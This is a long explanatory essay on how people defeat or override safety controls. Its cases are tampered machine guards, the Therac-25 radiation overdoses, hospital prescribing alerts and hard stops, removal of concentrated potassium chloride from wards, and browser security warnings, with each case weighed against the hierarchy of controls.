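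According to DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, the experts' answers implied that people had permanently or temporarily defeated the protective devices on at least 37 percent of stationary industrial machines. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article in a German newsletter on safety standards, instead gives 37 percent as the share of protective devices defeated. These measures differ because one machine can have several devices. Both rely on experts' estimates rather than inspectors' counts.

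A later German survey, run from late 2019 to summer 2022, suggests that the problem has persisted. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that about 840 safety specialists said more than a quarter of machines had been tampered with. The survey attributes roughly 10,000 injuries a year to tampering, which management mostly tolerated. The lower percentage does not prove that tampering has declined, because DGUV recruited participants through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, and they may not be representative.

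Some people defeat guards to make their work easier or faster, but others have little choice. DGUV notes that workers sometimes have to bypass a protective device to do maintenance. According to KANBrief, guards are often defeated because a machine offers no safe way to set it up, adjust it or find a fault, and the practice is widespread on newer machines as well as obsolete ones. According to an article in the trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION, workers defeat guards, and employers let them, because they expect to benefit.

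A guard depends on people to fit it, inspect it and leave it in place. It keeps working until someone disables it, but after that it may protect nobody. Suppose a fitter has to watch a cutting head move to align it, but an interlock stops the machine whenever the door is open. The fitter tapes down the switch, finishes the job and forgets the tape. The next operator may not know that the machine now runs with its door open.

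A switch that is harder to tape down would not solve the fitter's problem, and might lead the fitter to find another way to bypass it. KANBrief recommends that designers pay more attention to users' needs, so that users have as little reason as possible to defeat the guard. DGUV points designers and employers to a matrix for assessing how strong the incentive to defeat a guard is. For the cutting machine, a designer could add a setup mode in which the head moves slowly with the door open, and only while the fitter holds down a button. The fitter could then align the head without bypassing the interlock, and the machine would still stop if the next operator opened the door during normal production.

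## The Therac-25: removed interlocks and a key to proceed

The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out protections that its own earlier model had and relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government files. They could not get detailed information about how the manufacturer developed its software, so they explain what the machine did better than why its designers built it that way.

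### One machine, two kinds of beam

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons to destroy tumours. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the electron beam to a safe concentration before it entered the patient. For deeper tumours, the electrons hit a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much electron current as electron mode.

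A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. In a third position it held a mirror, and a light replaced the beam so that the operator could line up the patient. The main hazard was that the accelerator could run at X-ray strength while the turntable was out of the X-ray position, with neither the target nor the filter in front of the patient.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven Therac-25s in the United States and Canada. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, but the overdoses hit smaller areas, so some patients survived much higher doses.

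| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of her arm and shoulder |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a new hip |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but less than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer, skin grafts, minor disability |
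| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis, and death after five months |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 when AECL recreated the fault | Brain injury, and death after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April from complications; already had terminal cancer |

### What the Therac-20 kept

AECL and a French company, CGR, built the earlier Therac-20 around an older machine that could run without a computer. The computer they added made the Therac-20 more convenient to use, but the original hardware protections stayed in place. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks kept the machine from running in an unsafe state.

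AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. Software took over much of the monitoring, including the check that the turntable was in the right place. The computer moved the turntable, read its position from three small switches and controlled whether the beam could come on.

Software checks and hardware interlocks are both engineering controls, so the hierarchy of controls does not by itself rank one above the other. But a hardware interlock on a separate circuit works independently of the software, so it can block a dangerous beam whichever programming error caused it, while a software check can fail along with the program it belongs to. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out programming errors. It gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, without explaining where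 the number came from.

The Therac-20 shared some software with the Therac-25 but had protective circuits, so it shows what the missing hardware would have done. The physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on the Therac-20 at a Chicago radiation therapy school whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. After the Texas accidents, he traced the failures to unusual ways of editing the settings. Leveson and Turner report that the same bug killed patients in Tyler. It was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

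The same fault blew a fuse on the Therac-20 and killed people on the Therac-25. This is closer to a controlled comparison than most accident histories offer, though it covers only one fault. The Therac-20's interlocks also had a drawback, because they contained the bug so well that nobody had needed to find it. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines until the bug turned up in both.

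### Eight seconds in Tyler

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center for his ninth treatment after surgery to remove a tumour from his back. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons. The operator settled him on the table, closed the door of the shielded room and sat down at the console outside.

The operator typed "x" for X-rays where she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen marked the settings as verified and showed that the beam was ready. She pressed "B" to turn it on.

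By then the software had begun setting up the machine for X-rays. The bending magnets took about eight seconds to set, and the program was meant to check for edits during that time. But after the first of several delays, it cleared the flag that kept it checking, so it missed any made later. A separate part of the program did register the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, while the beam settings stayed on X-rays. The software apparently had no check that the two matched.

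The beam came on, and after a moment the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine explained this as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it, so the display showed only 6 of the 202 requested units delivered, which made the dose look too low.

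The console also showed a "treatment pause", the less serious of the machine's two kinds of stop. After a pause, the operator could press "P" to proceed with the same settings. She pressed it, and the beam fired again.

The first shot had felt to the patient like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second hit him. The operator could not see or hear this because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She learned something was wrong when he pounded on the door.

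A doctor suspected an electric shock, and the centre treated other patients with the machine for the rest of the day. AECL engineers spent a day testing it and could not reproduce the fault. One of them reportedly said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, who died three weeks later.

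After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the keystrokes with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. The fault appeared only when they edited quickly, which took Hager some practice. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. Skilled operators were therefore more likely to trigger the fault, and more training in data entry would have made the machine more dangerous.

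### Why proceeding was reasonable

Operators frequently saw malfunction messages. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler machine often stopped or delayed treatment, but until March 1986 this had only caused inconvenience. In a clear case of habituation, one operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages.

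A message was weak evidence of danger. If each of the eleven machines had produced ten messages a day, 250 days a year, there would have been about 46,000 over the 20 months of the accidents, in which six patients received overdoses. An operator who assumed that a message was harmless would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Even that success rate was far too low when the operator's judgment was the only protection against a second lethal dose.

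Paying more attention would hardly have helped. The messages were numbered from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that AECL had expected only its own developers to see the messages. An operator who studied the console in Tyler would have concluded that the patient had received about 3 percent of his dose and still needed the rest, which was a good reason to press "P". The operator who testified about the messages also said her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she understood an overdose to be virtually impossible.

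The layout of the console encouraged the same choice. Proceeding was the risky action, but it took only one key. The other kind of stop, a "treatment suspend", forced the operator to reset the machine completely. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, recommends making actions that lead to a safe state easy and actions that can lead to danger hard.

Canadian regulators had noticed the problem before anyone was hurt in Texas. In Hamilton, the display showed "no dose" after each pause, and the operator kept pressing "P" until the fifth pause, when the machine suspended treatment. In November 1985 the regulators asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, so that "P" would no longer work. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. The Tyler operator pressed "P" once, so neither limit would have stopped her.

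### The corrective measures

AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents with a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. Operators would then have to reset the machine and retype the prescription to correct a mistake. This physically blocked one known sequence of keystrokes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the hazard.

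A different fault caused the second Yakima accident, in January 1987. The program added one to a counter each time it ran a setup routine, but the counter could only hold values up to 255. On every 256th pass it rolled over to zero, which made the program skip the turntable check. The operator gave the command to move the turntable out of its mirror position at exactly that moment. The beam later came on with the mirror still in place, and when the machine paused, he pressed "P" to proceed.

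The FDA concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. In February 1987 it asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. AECL issued the final version of its corrective plan that July. The table sorts the main measures by rank and applies them to the March 1986 accident. The ranks and the last column are inferences from Leveson and Turner's account of the measures and the fault.

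| Rank | Measure | Would it have stopped the March 1986 overdose whatever the operator did? |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination or substitution | None, since the beam is also the treatment | – |
| Engineering, independent of software | Hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse | Yes, after the first pulse |
| Engineering | Interlock between the bending magnet and the X-ray target and filter | Probably, before the beam started |
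| Engineering | No beam with the turntable in the mirror position or between positions | No, because the turntable was in the electron position |
| Engineering | Foot switch that the operator must hold down while parts move | No, because it controls movement, not the beam |
| Engineering, in software | Single-pulse shutdown | Yes, if the software worked |
| Engineering, in software | Repairs to the known Tyler and Yakima faults | Yes, but only for those faults |
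| Administrative | Suspension after dose faults, with all settings retyped | No, though it could have prevented the second shot |
| Administrative | Visible reading of the turntable's position | No |
| Administrative | Clearer messages and revised manuals | No |

Suspension is a forcing function, but it checks only that someone has typed the prescription again, which slows the operator down without detecting an overdose. The April patient's case shows its limits most clearly, because the beam had already given him a fatal dose by the time the machine stopped and the operator ran to him. A reading of the turntable's position would not have helped either patient in Tyler, since the turntable was where the operator wanted it.

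The hardware shutdown circuit is the strongest measure on the list because it works even when no one knows which bug is responsible. The old machine had also shut itself down in Tyler, but only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds, while the new circuit needed just one. The FDA's Ed Miller wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem but was confident the added hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophic results.

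### Why an interlock is not enough

AECL's removal of the interlocks does not fully explain the deaths. Leveson and Turner advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, but they warn against blaming an accident on any single cause. They also point to poor software engineering, unrealistic risk estimates and AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries. They call the user interface, which had attracted much of the attention, "really a side issue".

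The failure to follow up reports perhaps did as much harm as the missing hardware. Soon after the first accident, the physicist in Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the Hamilton accident, a consultant recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position, and the regulators and the clinic's lawyer asked for one. AECL suspected a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the failure. It improved the switches and the software that read them but did not install the independent device at the time.

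AECL then told hospitals that its analysis indicated at least a 100,000-fold improvement, but the changes had not fixed the machine. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn three months later, the staff doubted that the machine could be responsible, partly because of AECL's claim. They considered her heating pad instead, and X-rayed it to compare its wires with the pattern on her skin.

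An interlock also blocks only the condition its designer thought to detect. The rule against firing in the mirror position would have prevented the 1987 accident in Yakima but neither of the accidents in Tyler. A designer who relies on one interlock assumes that nothing else can cause the same harm, and AECL had made much the same assumption each time it repaired a fault. Hospitals therefore need someone to investigate when an interlock trips, even if nobody is hurt. The Chicago Therac-20 had blown fuses since the school acquired it, and an earlier investigation might have exposed the bug before it harmed a patient.

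## Hospital prescribing: alerts, hard stops and removing the drug

Doctors who prescribe by computer are in a similar position to the Therac-25 operators, who got used to messages that almost never meant danger. In many hospitals, a doctor enters each drug order into software that checks it for allergies, excessive doses and dangerous combinations. When the software finds a problem, it can either show an alert that the doctor may dismiss (a soft stop) or block the order (a hard stop). A hospital can also take a dangerous drug off the ward so that nobody there can give it by mistake. These three controls run from near the bottom of the hierarchy to the top. They are a harder test of the ranking than a power press is, because the hazard is a medicine that some patients urgently need.

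### How often doctors override alerts

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on drug safety alerts and found that doctors usually overrode between 49 and 96 percent of them. The rate varied with the subject of the alert. The table gives the results of one of the studies, which covered 87,789 orders over 11 months.

| Subject of the alert | Override rate, serious alerts | Override rate, less serious alerts |
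|---|---|---|
| Overdose | 27% | 53% |
| Contraindication (a reason why this patient should not have the drug) | 73% | 85% |
| Interaction with another drug | 85% | 93% |

Doctors in this study heeded most of the serious overdose alerts, perhaps because a wrong dose is easy to recognise and correct, but they overrode most of the others. More serious alerts were not always heeded more often. In another study, doctors overrode 89 percent of the most serious interaction alerts and 85 percent of the least serious. In a third study, the override rate was 57 percent even for seven interactions that can kill. In a fourth, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50 to 75 percent over five years, as habituation would predict.

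Newer studies have not found lower override rates. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pools 16 articles and reports a rate of 90 percent. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed put the average at 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. Because results vary this much, neither average is a good guide to any particular hospital. Override rates can be even higher for allergy alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) covers 101,492 allergy alerts from a single year, an average of 11 for each patient who had any. Prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of all these alerts and 98.5 percent of those where the recorded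 allergy was life-threatening.

### Justified and mistaken overrides

These rates measure how often doctors reject alerts, not how often they are wrong to. Suppose a system shows 1,000 alerts, and 50 of them are for orders that should be changed. If doctors change those 50, the override rate is 95 percent and every patient gets the right drug. If they change 50 of the other orders instead, the override rate is still 95 percent, but the alerts have made those orders worse and the dangerous ones go ahead unchanged.

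Van der Sijs and colleagues separate justified alert overrides from unjustified ones. An override is justified if the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, if the patient has taken the drug combination before without trouble, or if the alert came from an out-of-date record. It is unjustified if the doctor did not read the alert, misunderstood it or clicked the wrong button. Sometimes a doctor makes the reverse mistake and cancels a good order because of an alert.

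Reviewers in two of the studies judged 36.5 and 39 percent of the alerts to be false alarms. In one of these studies, when doctors had overridden a valid alert, the reviewers agreed with them 95.6 percent of the time. The other study, which looked at doses for patients with poor kidney function, was less reassuring because doctors overrode 48 percent of the correct alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found an even wider spread, with inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2 percent in one study to over 90 percent in another. Finding out whether a hospital's overrides are dangerous therefore requires checking that hospital's patients.

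Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. In three older studies, adverse events followed 2.3, 2.5 and 6 percent of overridden alerts, though a drug can harm a patient even when the doctor was right to prescribe it. Two of the three also counted preventable events, which followed 0.8 percent of overrides in one study and none in the other. If 0.8 percent were typical, a hospital would have to block about 125 orders where doctors had overridden an alert to prevent one adverse event, and some of the other 124 patients would need the drug.

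Doctors gave alert fatigue as their most important reason for overriding alerts, and they blamed it on alerts that were trivial, irrelevant or repeated. In one survey, 22 percent of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them. Fatigue may not be the whole explanation, because a doctor who isn't fatigued can also dismiss a useless alert. In one group of doctors who saw an average of 1.3 interaction alerts a day, those who saw more alerts did not override a noticeably larger share.

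Alerts can still be worth having if the few that doctors heed are the ones that matter. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit there too. In one exception, surgical wound infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten the course of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Following an alert can harm patients if its advice is wrong for them.

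Van der Sijs and colleagues mainly propose showing fewer alerts. Software can use a patient's age, weight and blood results to suppress irrelevant alerts, and it can send less urgent ones to a pharmacist or nurse. They also suggest making alerts about potentially fatal errors difficult to override. A team at the University of Pennsylvania tried this in a randomised trial.

### A hard stop for warfarin

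Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the university's main hospital already phoned doctors who ordered the two together, but some doctors went ahead anyway. Brian Strom, who led the trial, considered the interaction one of the very few that researchers had shown to matter, so it seemed a good candidate for a block.

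*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that began in August 2006. The team randomly assigned clinicians at two hospitals, most of them resident physicians, to a new block (985 clinicians) or the existing phone call from a pharmacist (986). When a clinician in the first group ordered one drug for a patient who was already on the other, a pop-up appeared stating that the system could not process the order. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians had two ways around it. They could phone the pharmacy or record that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option only seven times.

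Clinicians in the blocked group reordered the drug about half as often as those in the other group (42.8 percent against 86.5 percent), where the computer recorded the same situation without showing a pop-up. They did not reorder within ten minutes of 111 of the 194 alerts (57.2 percent), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5 percent) in the other group. Strom and Schinnar describe the blocked group as 88 percent less likely to reorder, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.12, and odds ratios exaggerate differences when the outcome is common. The block's effect was largest in the first three months and then weakened, although the groups still differed at the end.

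The ten-minute measure can mislead in both directions. The pop-up told clinicians ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic, after which their warfarin order would go through. Someone who did this promptly would apparently have counted as a failure, and HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders in the blocked group were for warfarin. A doctor who forgot to pursue an order for an antibiotic the patient needed would have counted as a success.

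Something like this happened to four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early, in February 2007. The board had at first hesitated to approve the trial because it was so sure the block would work that it thought denying it to half the clinicians might be unethical.

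Alerts in the blocked group involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay. Strom thought clinicians had probably got distracted before they phoned the pharmacy, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. A phone call involves a second person and takes longer than the one click a doctor needs to get past a soft stop. If something interrupts the call, the patient goes without the drug.

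In an editorial published with the trial, the physician David Bates argued that delaying the antibiotic was more dangerous for these patients than giving the combination would have been, because the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections. The trial could not show whether the block did more good than harm, because nobody had counted the bleeds it prevented.

### When a block does more good than harm

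The trade-off can be written as a simple condition. Let p be the share of blocked orders that patients actually need. Let H be the average harm from letting through an order that the patient does not need, and D the average harm from delaying one that the patient does need. If the block stops every order at first, it does more good than harm when

(1 − p) × H > p × D

On a power press, p is zero because no operator needs a hand in the die when the ram comes down. Two-hand buttons can therefore block every such stroke without preventing any necessary work. In prescribing, p is sometimes close to zero. Strom's example of a suitable hard stop is one that blocks isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant patient.

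Warfarin and the antibiotic are different because some patients have good reason to take both. After the trial, when the two hospitals had gone back to phone calls from pharmacists, about 300 patients a year still received the combination. Suppose one in ten blocked orders is necessary, and that delaying a necessary order does 10 units of harm while filling an unnecessary one does 1. The block then prevents an average of 0.9 units of harm per order and causes 1.0, so it makes patients slightly worse off. If only one order in 20 is necessary, the block prevents 0.95 units and causes 0.5, and the hospital should keep it.

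A designer can also reduce D by making the block quicker to get around, which is why Strom suggested simplifying the process. But this also makes it easier for clinicians to order the drug for patients who do not need it, and if a hard stop is easy enough to get around, it works like any other alert.

### Taking potassium chloride off the ward

Doctors give potassium to patients whose blood contains too little of it, but injecting the concentrated solution can stop the heart. For years, hospital wards kept plastic ampoules of concentrated potassium chloride that looked much like ampoules of salt solution and sterile water. Staff sometimes picked up the wrong one to flush a drip or dissolve an antibiotic, and patients died. A prescribing alert cannot prevent this mistake, because the doctor may have ordered the right drug.

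One response is to warn staff. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* (2016) describes an Israeli hospital with over 800 beds that had until recently supplied the concentrate to every ward. Staff stored it in a separate cupboard with a sticker marking it as high-risk. In 2002, the National Patient Safety Agency went further and told hospitals in England and Wales to restrict the concentrate to intensive care and similar units. Other wards were to use bags of potassium already diluted by a manufacturer or pharmacy.

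For *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert* (2005), Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues sent researchers to 20 hospital trusts in the three months after the deadline. The researchers searched the drug cupboards, trolleys and preparation surfaces of 207 clinical areas. Five of the 125 areas without permission to keep the concentrate still had some, and only one of those five was a general medical ward. The study reports 98 percent compliance, calculated across all 207 areas. The figure for the 125 areas that were supposed to have none is 96 percent, which is still high.

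The agency also imposed paperwork on the units that kept the drug, including a second signature each time. Staff followed this part less well. Researchers found recording errors in 20 of the 87 areas that held the concentrate (23 percent). The agency issued both instructions to the same hospitals on the same date, so the difference in compliance is a small test of the hierarchy. Once a pharmacist had cleared a cupboard, staff only had to keep the drug out, whereas they had to get the second signature every time, and one intensive care unit openly refused to do so.

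Removing the ampoules also protected patients when staff did not know about the new policy, because the ampoules were not there to pick up. Only 30 percent of the junior doctors interviewed knew about it, compared with nearly 80 percent of nurses.

These results probably overstate the policy's effect somewhat. The trusts had about six weeks' notice of the inspection, and 19 of the 20 had done something to reduce their use of the concentrate before the agency acted. The inspection also did not show whether the drug stayed off the wards in later years.

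### Supply problems and remaining deaths

Some ward patients still needed potassium, so the policy depended on a steady supply of diluted bags. Demand rose suddenly, and one pharmacist told Lankshear and colleagues that the hospital had waited three months for bags of potassium in glucose. The pharmacist warned that staff would go back to the ampoules if the supply was unreliable. None of the 20 trusts had an all-night pharmacy. A ward that ran out usually tried to borrow from another ward or an emergency cupboard before calling in a pharmacist. Some patients cannot have much fluid, which rules out the more dilute bags. One ward sister complained that the concentrate for these patients was hard to get at night.

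The replacement also brought some of the hazard back. For patients who needed a lot of potassium in little fluid, hospitals bought bags of a stronger solution that many clinicians had never used. It was less concentrated than the ampoules but could still cause harm. One pharmacist reported that a consultant had injected it rapidly into a vein in a patient's arm or leg.

Lankshear and colleagues counted ampoules, not injuries, so their study cannot show how many lives the policy saved. Virtually all US hospitals have also taken the concentrate off ordinary wards, and fatal errors have reportedly fallen since. Finnish intensive care units may still stock the concentrate, and Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen (2026), in *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards*, examined 440 potassium incidents that staff in these units reported between 2007 and 2017.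 In 90 of them, someone had picked up a potassium ampoule instead of another medicine. Intensive care nurses handle potassium routinely, so familiarity with the drug evidently does not prevent this mistake. Reporting was voluntary and the study did not include ordinary wards, so it cannot show how much safer a ward becomes without the ampoules.

Removing the concentrate from wards would not have prevented every death. One of the Finnish patients died after someone misheard or misunderstood the name of a medicine. Hospitals also cannot remove the concentrate entirely. In 2004 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would ban potassium vials that resembled vials of water, and the minister replied that the concentrate had to remain available because procedures such as heart bypass surgery require it (Hansard, 2004). The 2002 policy therefore amounted to elimination on ordinary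 wards but substitution for the hospital as a whole, with locked cupboards and signatures for the units that kept the drug. A more distinctive ampoule would have helped those units, and 18 of the managers and ward staff interviewed wanted clearer packaging.

Removing the drug caused less trouble than the warfarin block, mainly because most patients could get their potassium another way. In the condition above, p was close to zero on an ordinary ward as long as the diluted bags arrived. When the bags did not arrive, the ward was in the same position as a doctor who could not reach the pharmacy.

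### Rank or fit

Some health-care researchers think cases like the warfarin trial count against the hierarchy itself. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, studied teams at four British hospitals that had learned to look for hazards before anyone was hurt. Two teams worked on medication errors, one on sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and one on blood clots. Together they planned 42 controls. Using NIOSH's ranking, the researchers classed 35 as administrative, six as engineering and one as substitution, which was a plan to replace a mixture of older clot-prevention devices with a standard pump.

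Liberati and colleagues suspect that the ranking is a poor way to judge hospitals' controls, though another interpretation is that hospitals choose controls badly. They make three objections to the ranking.

They argue that the hierarchy sorts controls by their visible form, regardless of quality. A lecture and a realistic team simulation both count as training, so both rank low. The 35 administrative controls are a mixed group, including a trolley that keeps sepsis equipment in one place, extra nursing support, and a monthly noticeboard naming the best performers. Measures of similar rank also had very different results among the Swedish telephone company's drivers. These differences are a good reason not to reject a control because of its rank alone, but they do not show that the order is wrong on average, because good and bad versions exist at every rank.

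Their next objection is that a control has to fit its hazard. If staff do not know how to carry out a procedure, training them may achieve more than new equipment. The warfarin trial supports this, since a higher-ranked control delayed treatment that patients needed. Sepsis also supports it, because a guard works by keeping people away from something dangerous, while a patient with sepsis is in danger from inaction and needs a doctor or nurse to notice. Two of the four teams were working on conditions that staff had to recognise and treat promptly, which may partly explain why so many of their controls relied on people.

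The last objection is that a ranking leaves out the organisation that has to make the control work. Managers need to support it, for example, and respected clinicians need to accept it. Removing potassium chloride did depend on organisational support. Pharmacists said that the national instruction had given them the authority to do what they already wanted, and the policy would have failed without a supply of diluted bags. But managers also have to pay for a training course and staff have to attend it, and both have to do so again the following year. Organisational support matters at every rank, so this objection is not a reason to prefer training to removal.

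Liberati and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that applying the hierarchy in a straightforward way "lacks validity and usefulness" in clinical settings. They classified the 42 controls but did not measure whether any of them reduced harm. Their count would be the same whether the administrative controls had worked well or the teams had chosen what was cheap and within their power. Danish safety coordinators also relied mostly on administrative controls, in an industry where few people doubt that guards and scaffolding work better than reminders. Better evidence would compare what happened to patients or staff after each kind of control. The needlestick studies in the Campbell review did this for one hazard, and their results favoured engineering controls.

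Other researchers use much the same ranking to criticise hospitals. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) examined 14 investigations at an English mental health trust, seven from before and seven from after a national reform meant to shift investigators' attention from individual mistakes to the system around them. Administrative controls made up 47 of the 57 recommendations before the reform and 121 of the 136 after it. In both periods, the most common type of recommendation reminded staff of an existing policy or standard. One recommendation called on professionals to show "in-depth professional curiosity", and a poor fit between the hierarchy and health care seems unlikely to explain why it was rated weak.

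Challinor and colleagues want investigators to develop stronger controls. They note that NIOSH and the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which has a similar ranking, both favour the higher tiers because these change the system more reliably. But they accept part of the criticism. Engineering controls suit stable hazards and standard procedures, whereas a mental health patient's risk changes and depends on what the patient decides to do. An alarm on top of a door can guard against one method of suicide, but a patient may find another. Like Liberati and colleagues, they graded the recommendations without following them up, so their study does not show that the stronger ones worked better.

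Liberati and colleagues do see a use for the hierarchy as a list of prompts. They cite a tool by Card and colleagues that takes people through the types of control one at a time after a risk assessment. People who used it came up with more options, and more varied ones. For warfarin, using a list like this might have led people to an option between a phone call and a block. The software could prompt the prescriber for the reason for the antibiotic, release the first dose if it was urgent, and require a pharmacist to review the combination before the second.

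## Browser security warnings and the removal of the override

Like hospitals, browser makers must choose between alerts and hard stops, but they can study the choice more easily because they can count how millions of people respond. Since 2013 they have made their warnings much more effective. They have also removed the option to dismiss some warnings, and the spread of encryption has made many others unnecessary.

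### What a certificate warning means

When someone opens an address that begins with "https", the browser encrypts the traffic so that nobody between the computer and the website can read or change it. Encryption does not help if the machine at the other end belongs to an eavesdropper, so the browser also checks the site's certificate, a digital document in which an organisation the browser trusts vouches for the site's identity. If the check fails, the browser stops the connection and shows a full-page warning, which researchers often call an SSL warning, after an early version of the encryption system.

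A failed check can mean an attack. In the Google team's paper *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues note that people in Syria saw these warnings when the telecom ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users, and people in China saw them during attacks on Google and GitHub. Usually the cause is harmless. The certificate may have expired or cover a slightly different address, the site's operator may have issued it without using a trusted organisation, or a café's wifi login page may have interrupted the connection. The browser usually cannot tell these cases from an attack. Wanner's 2015 commentary on that paper, also titled *Improving SSL Warnings*, attributes the vast majority of the errors to website operators' mistakes and only a very small fraction to attacks.

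Suppose one certificate warning in 1,000 signals an attack. Someone who sees one warning a month would wait about 83 years, on average, for a real one. It would look the same as the false alarms, so they would have little reason to trust it.

Browsers also warn about sites that spread malicious software (malware) or imitate other sites to steal passwords (phishing). These warnings are based on a list of dangerous sites that Google maintains, and they are almost always right. If people respond to how trustworthy a warning is, they should dismiss these warnings less often than certificate warnings.

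### What 25 million warnings showed

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested this with data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share statistics with the browsers' makers. The study recorded 25,405,944 warnings, mostly in May and June 2013, and calculated click-through rates, the browser equivalent of override rates.

| Type of warning | Click-through rate, Firefox | Click-through rate, Chrome |
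|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users turned back most of the time for five of the six warnings in the table, so they did not ignore all warnings. In both browsers, they dismissed certificate warnings more than three times as often as phishing warnings. Scepticism caused by false alarms would explain this difference, but the comparison does not prove it, since the warnings also differed in wording and in the sites where they appeared.

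The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warnings varied between 11.2 and 24.9 percent from week to week, while the rate for Firefox's hardly changed. Akhawe and Felt suspect that advertisements caused the swings. If a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a dangerous address, Chrome put a warning in front of the whole page, and users who trusted the site may not have believed it. Firefox blocked the advertisement and showed the rest of the page, so its users did not have to decide whether to believe a warning.

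People can respond differently to different warnings without reading them closely. Chrome users clicked for more explanation on only 1.6 percent of certificate warnings. They dismissed the most common certificate error 81.8 percent of the time, and about half of the people who dismissed it did so in less than 1.7 seconds. They dismissed warnings about expired certificates, which are rarer, 57.4 percent of the time, and about half of those people took less than 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret the faster and more frequent dismissal of the common error as a sign of fatigue.

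Technical skill did not make people more careful. On Firefox, Linux users, who are presumably more technical, dismissed 34.8 percent of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users, although Linux does not prevent anyone from typing a password into a fake site.

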